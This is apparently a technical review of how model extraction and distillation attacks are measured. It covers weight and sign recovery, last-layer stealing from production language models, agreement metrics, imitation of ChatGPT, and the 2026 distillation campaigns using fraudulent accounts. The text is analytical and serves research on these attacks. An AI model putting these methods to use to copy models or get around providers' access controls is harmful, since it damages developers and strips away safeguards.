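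Sign recovery is scored separately. On a larger MNIST network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, Ito and colleagues' basic method recovered 506 of 510 signs, while an older method recovered 337 from the same data. Guessing would get about 255 right, or 50%, so the older method's 66% is much weaker than it looks. Both methods received exact values for the other parameters they needed, which a real attacker would have to recover first. Ito and colleagues also note that the older method's tests on trained models had used the network's internals, even though the attack was designed for label-only access. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims exact recovery of every sign in polynomial time, also from labels.

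The share of correct signs is a poor measure of the quality of the whole copy. Liu and colleagues warn that one wrong sign typically makes the attack fail on the next layer, so even 99% correct signs may not be enough. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, found less accurate signs but high agreement on predictions when part of their attack had no access to the victim's weights. Their method then trains the copy on the victim's labels, which may compensate for wrong signs. High label agreement therefore does not show that an attack recovered the weights.

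Parameter distance also applies only in limited settings. It can only compare networks of the same shape, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) reports that almost all of these attacks assume the attacker knows the architecture. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that they also typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple ReLU networks, which rules out the larger 16-bit image models it studies.

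### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of much larger models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector of h numbers, then multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The attack targets only W.

Matching is a bigger problem here than in a ReLU network. For any invertible h × h matrix G, replacing W with W·G and multiplying the hidden vector by the inverse of G leaves every logit unchanged, so the attacker can recover W only up to an unknown G. To score the result, the researchers used least squares to find the G that brought the extracted matrix closest to the true W, and reported the RMS of the remaining differences.

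| Model | Hidden size h | RMS error after matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |

For comparison, Carlini and colleagues report an RMS difference of 2 × 10⁻² between the true weights and those of a randomly initialised model, which they describe as 100 to 500 times their own error. By the published figures, it is 250 times the error for LLaMA 7B but only about 30 to 40 times for the two OpenAI models. In the introduction, they give the OpenAI result as a "mean squared error" of 10⁻⁴, but the values in the table are root mean squares, which would be less than 10⁻⁶ when squared.

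Least squares could also make a poor extraction look good, because G has h² adjustable numbers. If h were as large as l, almost any matrix would fit perfectly. The risk is small with LLaMA 7B's dimensions. A random matrix with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns could account for only about 13% of the sum of squares of the true weights, leaving an RMS error of about 93% of the weights' RMS size. The small errors in the table therefore reflect real recovery of the weights.

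*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement, also due to Carlini and colleagues, that narrows G to an orthogonal matrix, one that only rotates or reflects, which leaves about half as many free numbers. Allowing only orthogonal matrices in the matching cannot lower the error for the same extracted W and may raise it, so evaluators who report an RMS error need to state which matrices they allowed.

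The attack also recovers h itself, which requires no matching. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes found for its models were exactly right. For GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors effectively vary in only 757 dimensions. This answer is wrong for the architecture, but it correctly describes what can be learned from the model's outputs. The recovered layer's behaviour can't be measured on its own, because the layer needs hidden vectors from the rest of the model to produce logits.

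## Judging copies of language models

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it acts as a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and the classifier measures apply with little change. They don't carry over directly to whole answers, which can run to hundreds of tokens, because many different texts may answer a question equally well. Services also usually sample, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. The same prompt will often get different answers, so even an exact copy would often answer differently from its victim.

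### How often the victim agrees with itself

Self-agreement is the score that two of the victim's answers to the same prompt get when an evaluator compares them with each other. An exact copy would reach the same level, so a paper that compares sampled answers should report it as the reference. If the victim gives answer y with probability p(y) and the copy gives it with probability q(y), then for one prompt:

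self-agreement = Σ p(y)²

agreement between copy and victim = Σ p(y) q(y)

Suppose the victim answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. A perfect copy would therefore agree with the victim only 58% of the time, which looks like a poor score for a yes-or-no question.

Self-agreement is not an upper limit, though. A copy that always answers "yes" would match this victim 70% of the time, although it is a worse imitation. The evaluator can detect the problem by also drawing two answers from the copy:

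victim's self-agreement + copy's self-agreement − 2 × agreement between them = Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

The result is zero only if both models give every answer the same probability. For the copy that always answers "yes", it is 0.58 + 1 − 1.40, or 0.18. An attacker who sees only sampled answers, not their probabilities, can still estimate the result, but this takes many samples and works only if the answers are short enough for the same one to appear more than once.

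If the service allows it, the evaluator can instead set the temperature close to zero, so that the model takes the most probable token every time. The answers are then nearly repeatable, and the evaluator can count matches as for a classifier. But the copy that always answers "yes" would score 100%, because the victim would no longer give the "no" answers it sometimes gives at higher temperatures.

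### One token at a time

To measure next-token agreement, the evaluator gives both models the same prefix (the text so far) and checks whether they have the same most probable next token, repeating this at every position. Both models continue from the same text even if they would have written something different.

Much of any text is predictable, so competent models score high on next-token agreement even if they are unrelated. Suppose spelling and grammar determine 160 of the 200 tokens in an answer. A copy that gets these right and matches the victim on only half of the other 40 has an agreement of 90%. The evaluator therefore needs an unrelated model's score on the same prefixes for comparison, or a correction for chance like the one used for classifiers.

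Per-token KL divergence compares the models' full probability vectors after each prefix. If the victim wrote the prefixes, these divergences add up to the divergence between the models' whole answers:

KL(whole answers) = sum over positions of the average KL(p‖q) after the victim's own prefixes

An average KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.02 nats over a 200-token answer. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers is then at most 0.1, so the share of answers with any given property, such as refusing the request, can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats and the bound is 1, which holds for any two models. Adding up the per-token values is also valid only if the prefixes come from the victim's own answers. A copy may match the victim closely on encyclopedia articles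 but diverge from it partway through those answers.

Attackers can seldom compute per-token KL. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues write in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that users of services such as ChatGPT cannot see next-token probabilities. Even a researcher with both models' weights may have trouble computing it if the copy started from another developer's base model, because the two models probably split words into different tokens. The evaluator would then have to regroup the tokens before comparing the models' predictions.

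### From tokens to whole answers

Two models can agree on nearly every token and still produce few identical answers. Suppose both always take the most probable token and agree on 99% of tokens after prefixes from the victim's answers. A 200-token answer is identical only if they agree at every step. If disagreements are independent, the probability is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

Only about 13% of the answers are then identical. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and rates.

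| Agreement per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 13.4% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

Disagreements in real text are unlikely to be independent, and the share of identical answers depends heavily on how they cluster. If two models agree perfectly on 90% of the prompts and disagree on a tenth of the tokens in the rest, agreement per token is 99% and 90% of the answers are identical. If every answer is 200 tokens long and contains exactly two differing tokens, agreement per token is also 99%, but no answers are identical. Readers can't tell from the per-token rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

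Exact match also counts all differences equally. Replacing "big" with "large" is as much a failure as replacing "5 mg" with "50 mg".

Exact match is useless for long answers when the models' outputs are sampled. If two samples of the victim's next token match 80% of the time, the probability that two of its 200-token answers match is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Exact match suits answers that are a number, a name or a choice from a list.

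### Overlap with the victim's text

For longer answers, evaluators often count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in one text also occur in a reference text, and penalizes texts that are too short. It measures quality, much as test accuracy does, when the reference is a human translation, and agreement with the victim when the reference is the victim's translation. Two good translators may score well against human references and much lower against each other, so a paper has to specify which reference it used.

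BLEU was used to judge copies before chatbots became common. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies of translation services on the services' own output, then used the copies to find small changes to a sentence that made the original services mistranslate it. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English plea for help led Google's system to give the temperature in German as 22°C. The wrong translation shares five of its six words with a correct one, so a measure that counts shared words would rate it as a close match. Wallace and colleagues also reported the transfer rate, which is how often changes that caused errors in a copy also caused errors in the original service.

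Overlap scores have no natural passing mark, so they need self-agreement as a reference even more than exact match does. Gudibande and colleagues trained copies of ChatGPT on its public conversations and compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's. To measure self-agreement, they compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first. They also tested the base model, LLaMA, before any training on ChatGPT's answers. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the gap between the base model's score and ChatGPT's self-agreement the copy closes.

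| Comparison with ChatGPT's answer | Base model | Copy | Second ChatGPT answer | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list if ChatGPT's answer does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Has a summary paragraph if ChatGPT's answer does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation of answer lengths | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |

Judging by the fourth column, the copy appears to have learned most of what is repeatable in ChatGPT's choice of words, although its word overlap of 42.5 would suggest a poor copy if read alone. That copy was trained on 150 million tokens, but one trained on 20 million already reached 40.4.

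Gudibande and colleagues call the second ChatGPT answer a rough upper bound, but a copy could exceed it. A copy that put a list in every answer would score 100% in the first row, 17 points above ChatGPT. The measures in the table also concern form, so a copy could do well on all of them with false answers.

Scores that compare meaning instead of words give credit for paraphrases, but they may miss a changed number or a dropped "not".

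### Perplexity and benchmark scores

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, list four measures of how closely a copy's behaviour matches its victim's:

- The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two models produce equivalent outputs. The definition leaves open what counts as equivalent, which for free text is most of the problem.
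- Behavioural consistency is how reliably the copy reproduces particular patterns in the victim's behaviour.
- Performance correlation is how closely the two models' scores on standard benchmarks move together.
- Perplexity similarity compares how well each model predicts text.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average −ln probability per token. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5. A copy's low perplexity on the victim's answers may mean that it has learned to predict the victim, or only that the answers are predictable. Subtracting the victim's own figure separates the two:

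ln(copy's perplexity) − ln(victim's perplexity) ≈ KL per token

For text that the victim sampled at its normal settings, the copy's divergence from the victim is the natural log of the copy's perplexity on that text minus the natural log of the victim's. If the copy's perplexity is 2.2 and the victim's is 2.0, the divergence is about 0.788 − 0.693 = 0.095 nats per token. An attacker without the victim's probabilities can compute only the first term, 0.788, which is an upper limit on the divergence and a loose one in this example.

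Equal perplexities on text that neither the victim nor the copy generated are weak evidence that the two models make similar predictions. Suppose a text contains word A at one position and word B at another. At both positions, the victim gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the copy gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. Both models have a perplexity of 2.5 over these two positions, but the victim ranks A first at both and the copy ranks B first.

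Performance correlation has a similar weakness. If the victim scores 90%, 70% and 50% on three benchmarks and the copy scores 60%, 40% and 20%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the copy is 30 points worse on each. Unrelated models also tend to score low on the same benchmarks, so their scores may correlate strongly.

Benchmark scores correspond to test accuracy and need the same baseline without the victim. If a benchmark has a fixed set of options, an evaluator who has both models' answers can also compute label agreement without querying either model again, including agreement on the questions that the victim gets wrong.

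### What raters thought of the ChatGPT imitations

Benchmarks cover only tasks with checkable answers, so evaluators also ask people, or another language model, to compare answers. They can measure similarity to the victim by asking whether two answers make the same claims, or quality by asking which answer is better, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested copies of ChatGPT trained from base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared a copy's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the workers' did.

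An exact copy would win as often as it lost, so its expected score for "equal or better" is 50% plus half the share of ties, not 100%. If raters called 40% of the pairs equal, an exact copy would score 70%. By this measure alone, the imitation could have been as good as ChatGPT.

Tests with checkable answers gave a very different result. Gudibande and colleagues used three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Training on ChatGPT's public conversations did not improve the base model's score on any of them, and sometimes lowered it. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

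| Base model | No imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The researchers concluded that the copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that raters without the expertise or time to check had missed errors that were stated confidently. They had also excluded programming prompts, one of the copies' weak areas, from the rating because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

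The last column shows that imitation could work on a narrow task. ChatGPT generated the 6,000 questions and answers from ten examples, and training on them closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. It is unclear how much of this gain came from ChatGPT's knowledge, because the comparison includes no model trained on 6,000 questions with human answers. Some of the gain may have come from practice at giving short answers.

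### Reasoning models

The 2023 findings are a poor guide to what distillation can do now, because the base models were small by current standards and the copies learned mostly from finished answers to everyday prompts. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that the victim model could be used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and learns from scores, but they did not test this.

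Later distillation often uses reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. A trace can show the copy how to reach a solution, which the final answer may leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which distilled models matched or surpassed proprietary ones on relevant benchmarks, often with little training data. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes distillation campaigns aimed at reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It says that distillation brought "significant uplift" in these areas in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures.

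The two accounts differ on which tasks a copy improves at. In the 2023 experiments, copies improved only on tasks well represented in the data. Anthropic argues that reasoning ability carries over to other tasks, and reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects. An evaluator could test this by scoring the copy and its base model on tasks absent from the exchanges. Scoring a third model, trained for the same time on reasoning traces from another source, would show whether any gain came from this victim's traces or from training on reasoning traces in general.

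Refusals need to be tested separately. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic with more imitation data, as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does, but Anthropic maintains that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. Both may be right, because training data from everyday conversations contains refusals that data from coding sessions would mostly lack. Some safeguards are also separate from the model, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to block requests, so a copy would not include them.

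A reasoning model's trace may run to thousands of tokens, which is too long for exact match, but its final answer to a mathematical problem is often a single number that the evaluator can match exactly. If a problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, two unrelated models will seldom give the same one by chance. A shared wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than one on a four-option multiple-choice test, although common mistakes produce some matches between any two models. The evaluator should sample several answers per problem from each model, because the victim may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

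Comparing the reasoning traces themselves is harder for an outsider. According to Anthropic, Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, so they would be comparing the copy's full reasoning with a summary of the victim's.

### Distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report added more campaigns. The table lists the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company. The account figures are partial and often cover only one network or a shorter period.

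| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | – | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | – | over 3.4 million | part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February | – | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
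| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The totals don't show which campaign was most intense because the periods differ too much. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months come to about 250,000 a day, while DeepSeek's 12.1 million over two weeks come to about 860,000 a day. The published figures also can't all be added together. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier accusation by Anthropic that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, a period that overlaps with the one in the table.

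Neither of Anthropic's reports gives a measure of any copy's success. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the capability gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News' request for comment.

In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six companies and estimates that they extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". The advisory's summary describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says it led to significantly shorter development times and lower costs, but gives no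 figures for either.

The dates in its account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models whose output DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-5 could have contributed at most to later versions.

The number of exchanges measures access to the victim model and is unreliable even as a measure of training data. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, most of which went into cleaning text that the company had already collected. It alleges that DeepSeek and Xiaomi also had Claude grade other answers. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described similar pipelines to a US congressional committee in February, with stages for generating data, cleaning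 it and training on preferences. A model trained on Claude's grades might improve a good deal without writing like Claude, and any measure based on text similarity would miss this.

An outsider can compare models trained on Claude's answers with Claude itself, but cannot run the most informative baseline, which is the same model trained without those answers. Similar wording alone is weak evidence that a developer queried Claude, because the output of popular models is widely available online. For example, Gudibande and colleagues collected all the general ChatGPT conversations in their dataset from public sources, without querying ChatGPT.

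The comparison can also go wrong if the evaluator reaches the suspected copy through its developer's service. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If a service forwarded the evaluator's test prompts in this way, the evaluator would be comparing Claude with itself instead of with the suspected copy. The evaluator can avoid this problem by running the suspected model on their own computers if its weights are public.

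## Why results from different papers cannot be ranked together

A higher score in one paper than in another rarely shows that the higher-scoring attack is better. The papers may use the same word for different measures. Even if they measure the same thing, they usually differ in the victim model, the test inputs, the attacker's resources or the way they count queries, and any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two attacks.

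### Words with more than one meaning

Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean label agreement, not the share of correct answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* uses "transferability" to mean generalisation to related tasks, and defines fidelity only as how closely the copy matches the victim. That definition of fidelity would also cover output divergence and parameter distance.

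Papers describe the attacker just as loosely. Oksuz and colleagues object to the first term in the table below, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers on image classifiers use the other two inconsistently.

| Term | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The service returns only labels | The weights are hidden, but the service may return explanations or even gradients |
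| Data-free | The attack uses no real data at any stage | The attacker trains the copy without real data, but may use real images to build the generator that makes the queries |
| Original data | The victim's own training examples | Any examples from the same source |

If the victim trained on one half of a dataset and the attacker has the other half, the attacker has original data in the broad sense (data from the same dataset) but not in the narrow sense (the examples the victim trained on).

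Papers sometimes give an old measure a new name. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports "adversarial fidelity", the share of adversarial examples to which the copy and the victim give the same label. The paper first describes these examples as made for the victim, and later as made for the copy. Only the second was possible, because the victims were commercial services whose weights the researchers could not see. Unlike the transfer rate, adversarial fidelity falls when an altered stop sign fools both models but the copy labels it a speed limit sign and the victim labels it a yield sign.

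Accuracy and fidelity scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same test set, because papers can use different formulas. Juuti and colleagues, for example, reported agreement as a macro-averaged F-score. Readers therefore have to check each paper's formula, although Oliynyk and colleagues consider both metrics unambiguous and a shared test set sufficient for comparison.

### Twenty-four kinds of attacker

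Oliynyk and colleagues, who found no measure common to all 47 of the papers they reviewed on image classifiers, also sorted those papers by what the attacker knows:

- whether the copy has the victim's architecture (two options)
- whether the attacker has original data, other data for the same task, unrelated data or no real data (four options)
- whether the victim returns labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients (three options)

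This gives 24 combinations. A quarter of them have no studies, and more than half have at most three. The most common combination, in which the attacker has unrelated images, receives only labels and uses a different architecture from the victim's, has at most 11 papers, and two of those may not belong because they do not make the victim's architecture clear. The reviewers had to infer most of this from the experiments, since few papers defined their attacker explicitly and some defined one attacker but tested another.

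The scheme leaves out pre-training because too few papers report it. Only seven of the 47 specify whether the victim started from pre-trained weights, and 18 do so for the copy. Adding both as yes-or-no questions would raise the number of combinations from 24 to 96, about twice the number of papers.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a comparison is meaningful only between attacks that assume the same knowledge, which is slightly too strict. Suppose one attack gets only labels and reaches 90% agreement, while another gets probabilities and reaches 88% against the same victim, with the same queries and test inputs. A reader can rank the first attack higher because it reached higher agreement with less information. If it had reached only 86%, the reader could not rank the two, because the second attack's advantage might come entirely from the probabilities. Results under different assumptions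 can therefore be ordered only when one attack is at least as good in every respect, and few pairs of papers are similar enough in everything else to make that comparison possible.

### Different victims

In the MixMatch experiments, Jagielski and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 copy reached 93.29% accuracy, and its victim had 95.75%. A hypothetical copy with 90% accuracy and a victim at 91% would be less accurate but closer to its victim's accuracy.

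| | CIFAR-10 copy | Invented copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy | 93.29% | 90.00% |
| Victim's accuracy | 95.75% | 91.00% |
| Gap | 2.46 points | 1.00 point |
| Relative accuracy | 0.974 | 0.989 |

The CIFAR-10 copy ranks first by absolute accuracy and second by both relative figures. A thief who wants the most accurate model would use absolute accuracy, while a researcher who wants to know which attack came closer to its victim would use the relative figures. Neither ranking accounts for what each attacker could have achieved without the victim. Label agreement might not settle the order either, because the CIFAR-10 copy agrees with its victim on 93.99% of test images, and the invented copy's agreement could be anywhere from 81% to 99%, given its accuracy.

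Oliynyk and colleagues suggest two ways to make the victims comparable. Researchers can attack exactly the same model or train a new one until it performs about as well as the victim in the earlier paper. The second option is weaker, because two victims with equal accuracy may fail on different inputs and may not be equally easy to copy.

The victim model behind a commercial service can change without notice. Liang and colleagues studied such changes using HAPI, a collection of about 1.76 million recorded queries to commercial services from 2020 to 2022. Amazon's sentiment service gave the same label in 2021 as in 2020 to 83.20% of the film reviews in IMDB, a public dataset. An exact copy of the 2020 model would therefore have agreed with the 2021 model on 83.20% of those reviews.

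The same researchers ran one attack on recorded answers from Microsoft's facial emotion service. On FER+, a set of face photographs, agreement between the copy and the service rose by 5.93 points from 2020 to 2021, although the attack had not changed. A five-point improvement over the previous year's best result might therefore have come entirely from Microsoft's update. Nobody can now check such a result against the live service, because Microsoft has closed it.

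Services also differ in their labels. Amazon sorts faces into eight emotions, while Microsoft and Face++ use seven. On RAFDB, another set of face photographs, agreement was 63.53% with Amazon and 83.98% with Microsoft. Liang and colleagues list several possible causes of the gap, including the extra class, differences in training data, and differences in how each service processes images and scores.

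### Test sets and sampling error

Every agreement figure comes from a finite sample. If the observed agreement is p on n inputs drawn independently, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 95% agreement, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 inputs and about 1.4 points on 1,000. Researchers who use 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images as queries and test on the rest more than triple the margin and also change the set of test images. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend leaving a dataset's fixed test set untouched, because changing it makes even a valid attack hard to compare with earlier ones when the differences are small.

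The margin of error for the difference between two papers' scores is larger than the margin for either score alone. Suppose one attack scores 95.0% and another 95.5%, each on 10,000 inputs. If the two samples are independent, the difference of 0.5 points has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Two copies can be compared much more precisely when they are tested on the same inputs against the same victim and the results for each input are available. Inputs on which both copies match the victim, or both fail to, don't affect the difference. Suppose the second copy matches the victim on 100 inputs where the first does not, and the first matches it on 50 where the second does not. The difference is still 0.5 points, but its margin of error falls to about 0.24 points. If two papers publish only their totals, readers can't make this more precise comparison,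 even if both papers used the same test set and victim.

Repeating the attack does not reduce the error that comes from a small test set. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) presents an attack that uses counterfactual explanations, and averages agreement over 100 runs for each number of queries. One of its datasets has 506 records of Boston house prices, of which a quarter, about 126, are kept for evaluation. At 90% agreement, 126 records give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 100 runs average out the effects of the choice of queries and the random starting weights, but every run is tested on the same 126 records. Comparisons between attacks within the paper are more reliable than that margin suggests because all the attacks are tested on the same records, but this advantage is lost when comparing with results from a different sample of houses.

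Overlap between the attacker's queries and the test set can also raise a score. Suppose a copy agrees with its victim on 90% of new images and on 99% of images that it trained on. If 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were among the attacker's queries, the measured agreement would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 99% = 91.8%. The extra 1.8 points are about three times the margin of error.

The attacker's data can also overlap with the victim's training data. Some papers in the 47-paper review removed shared classes or images, while others kept them and reported how many there were. Both choices are reasonable, since a real attacker may have such images by accident, but they describe different attackers. Agreement between the copy and the victim also depends on the kind of input, so even two large, clean test sets can give different figures for the same copy.

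### Pre-training and the choice of optimiser

The copy's starting weights can matter more than the attack. Liang and colleagues trained the language models RoBERTa and XLNet to copy two sentiment-analysis services, using those services' answers to IMDB film reviews. Each copy started from either random weights or weights already trained on large amounts of text.

| Copy | Victim | Agreement from random weights | Agreement with pre-training |
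|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | Amazon | 36.39% | 84.50% |
| RoBERTa | Amazon | 53.94% | 78.96% |
| XLNet | Microsoft | 65.78% | 86.19% |
| RoBERTa | Microsoft | 73.61% | 86.11% |

Pre-training raises agreement with Amazon's service by 48 points for XLNet and 25 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa copies both services better when training starts from random weights, but with pre-training XLNet copies Amazon's better and the two copy Microsoft's equally well. Results from a paper that used pre-training and one that didn't would therefore favor different models. Pre-training made little difference for facial emotions, so its effect on one task doesn't predict its effect on another.

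The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the copy's weights during training, can have a comparable effect. With RoBERTa and Amazon's service, agreement was 42.93% using stochastic gradient descent and 81.20% using Lion, a newer optimiser. Liang and colleagues took the settings for each optimiser from earlier work, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Tuning may also explain part of the gap when a paper compares a carefully tuned new attack with an older one at its default settings, and readers cannot detect this from the final scores alone.

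### What counts as a query

A query budget is the most queries an attacker may make, and the number of queries is how many the attack needed. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers often use the two terms interchangeably. They therefore had to record the largest number of queries each paper used, although some attacks may have stopped improving long before that.

According to Liang and colleagues, InverseNet, an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, reached 45% agreement with 1,000 queries, 70% with 5,000, 81% with 10,000 and 82% with 15,000. A summary could report that it needs 15,000 queries, or that it needs 10,000 for one percentage point less agreement. A rival attack that reached 81% with 12,000 queries would appear to need fewer queries than InverseNet in the first summary and more in the second.

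Reported query counts sometimes leave out the inputs an attacker sends to the victim to make a validation set, which helps decide when to stop training or which settings to use. If an attack trains on 1,000 answers and validates on another 5,000, it has used 6,000 queries, but a paper might report only the first 1,000. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including validation queries in the budget and cite a paper by Jindal and colleagues as an example.

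Attacks that use explanations can also make query counts ambiguous. DualCF sends an input to the service, receives a counterfactual, and sends that back to obtain a second one, so each starting input requires two requests. Wang and colleagues plot agreement against the "size of queries", which could mean either starting inputs or requests. If it means starting inputs, DualCF's result at 20 used 40 requests and should be compared with the result at 40 for an attack that makes one request per input.

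The replies may also contain very different amounts of information. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of an MNIST classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Using gradients took a hundredth as many queries, but an input gradient for an MNIST picture has 784 numbers, one per pixel, so 10 gradients contain 7,840 numbers, almost eight times as many as the 1,000 labels. One request for certain kinds of explanation also makes the service run the model many times. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want papers to report the number of outside requests and, where possible, the number of times the victim model runs.

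Dividing the number of queries by the size of the training set gives yet another ranking. Fifty thousand queries amount to one per training image for CIFAR-10, but about 0.04 per image for ImageNet. Among the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks that made millions of queries used at least 100 per example. Other researchers divide by the number of weights in the victim model, or report the price of the queries. The price is easiest to interpret, but it leaves out the cost of training the copy and finding suitable settings.

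### Checkpoints and seeds

Researchers save the copy at regular intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Suppose a copy's agreement on the test set averages 94% but varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If those variations are independent, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 94.6% on average. A paper that reports the best checkpoint will therefore show a result about 0.6 points higher than a paper that reports the last one, even if the attack is the same.

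Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation data avoids this bias, but labelling that data uses queries. Fixing the length of training in advance avoids it without using any. Wang and colleagues stop after a set number of passes through the data, and Liang and colleagues stop after 200 passes in their comparison of optimisers.

Random seeds are a separate source of variation. Suppose two attacks are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If each paper reports a single run, one attack will appear to lead by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. If each paper averaged 100 runs, the apparent lead would exceed 0.28 points equally often.

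Three or five runs are better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. The ± figure after a score also needs to be defined, because it may be the standard deviation between runs, which doesn't shrink with more runs, or the standard error of the average, which does. With 25 runs, the standard deviation is five times the standard error.

### What changed when researchers reran earlier attacks

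Liang and colleagues tested published attacks on the services of Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Google, using shared datasets, training code and measures. They compared their results with six conclusions from earlier papers and judged one inconsistent and five partly inconsistent. The table gives four of the comparisons, with changes in percentage points.

| Subject | Earlier result | Result on commercial services |
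|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning (MixMatch), about 250 queries | +34.63 in accuracy on CIFAR-10 | +1.3 in agreement with Microsoft on RAFDB; +8.3 with Amazon on FER+ |
| Active learning, which selects the most informative queries | +0.98 in agreement on average on CIFAR-10; −0.62 at 25,000 queries | −0.3 to +0.8 with Microsoft on RAFDB; −1.4 to −0.3 on EXPW, another set of faces |
| Architecture of the copy | Differences of 10 to 30 in agreement | Less than 0.6 between four versions of one architecture |
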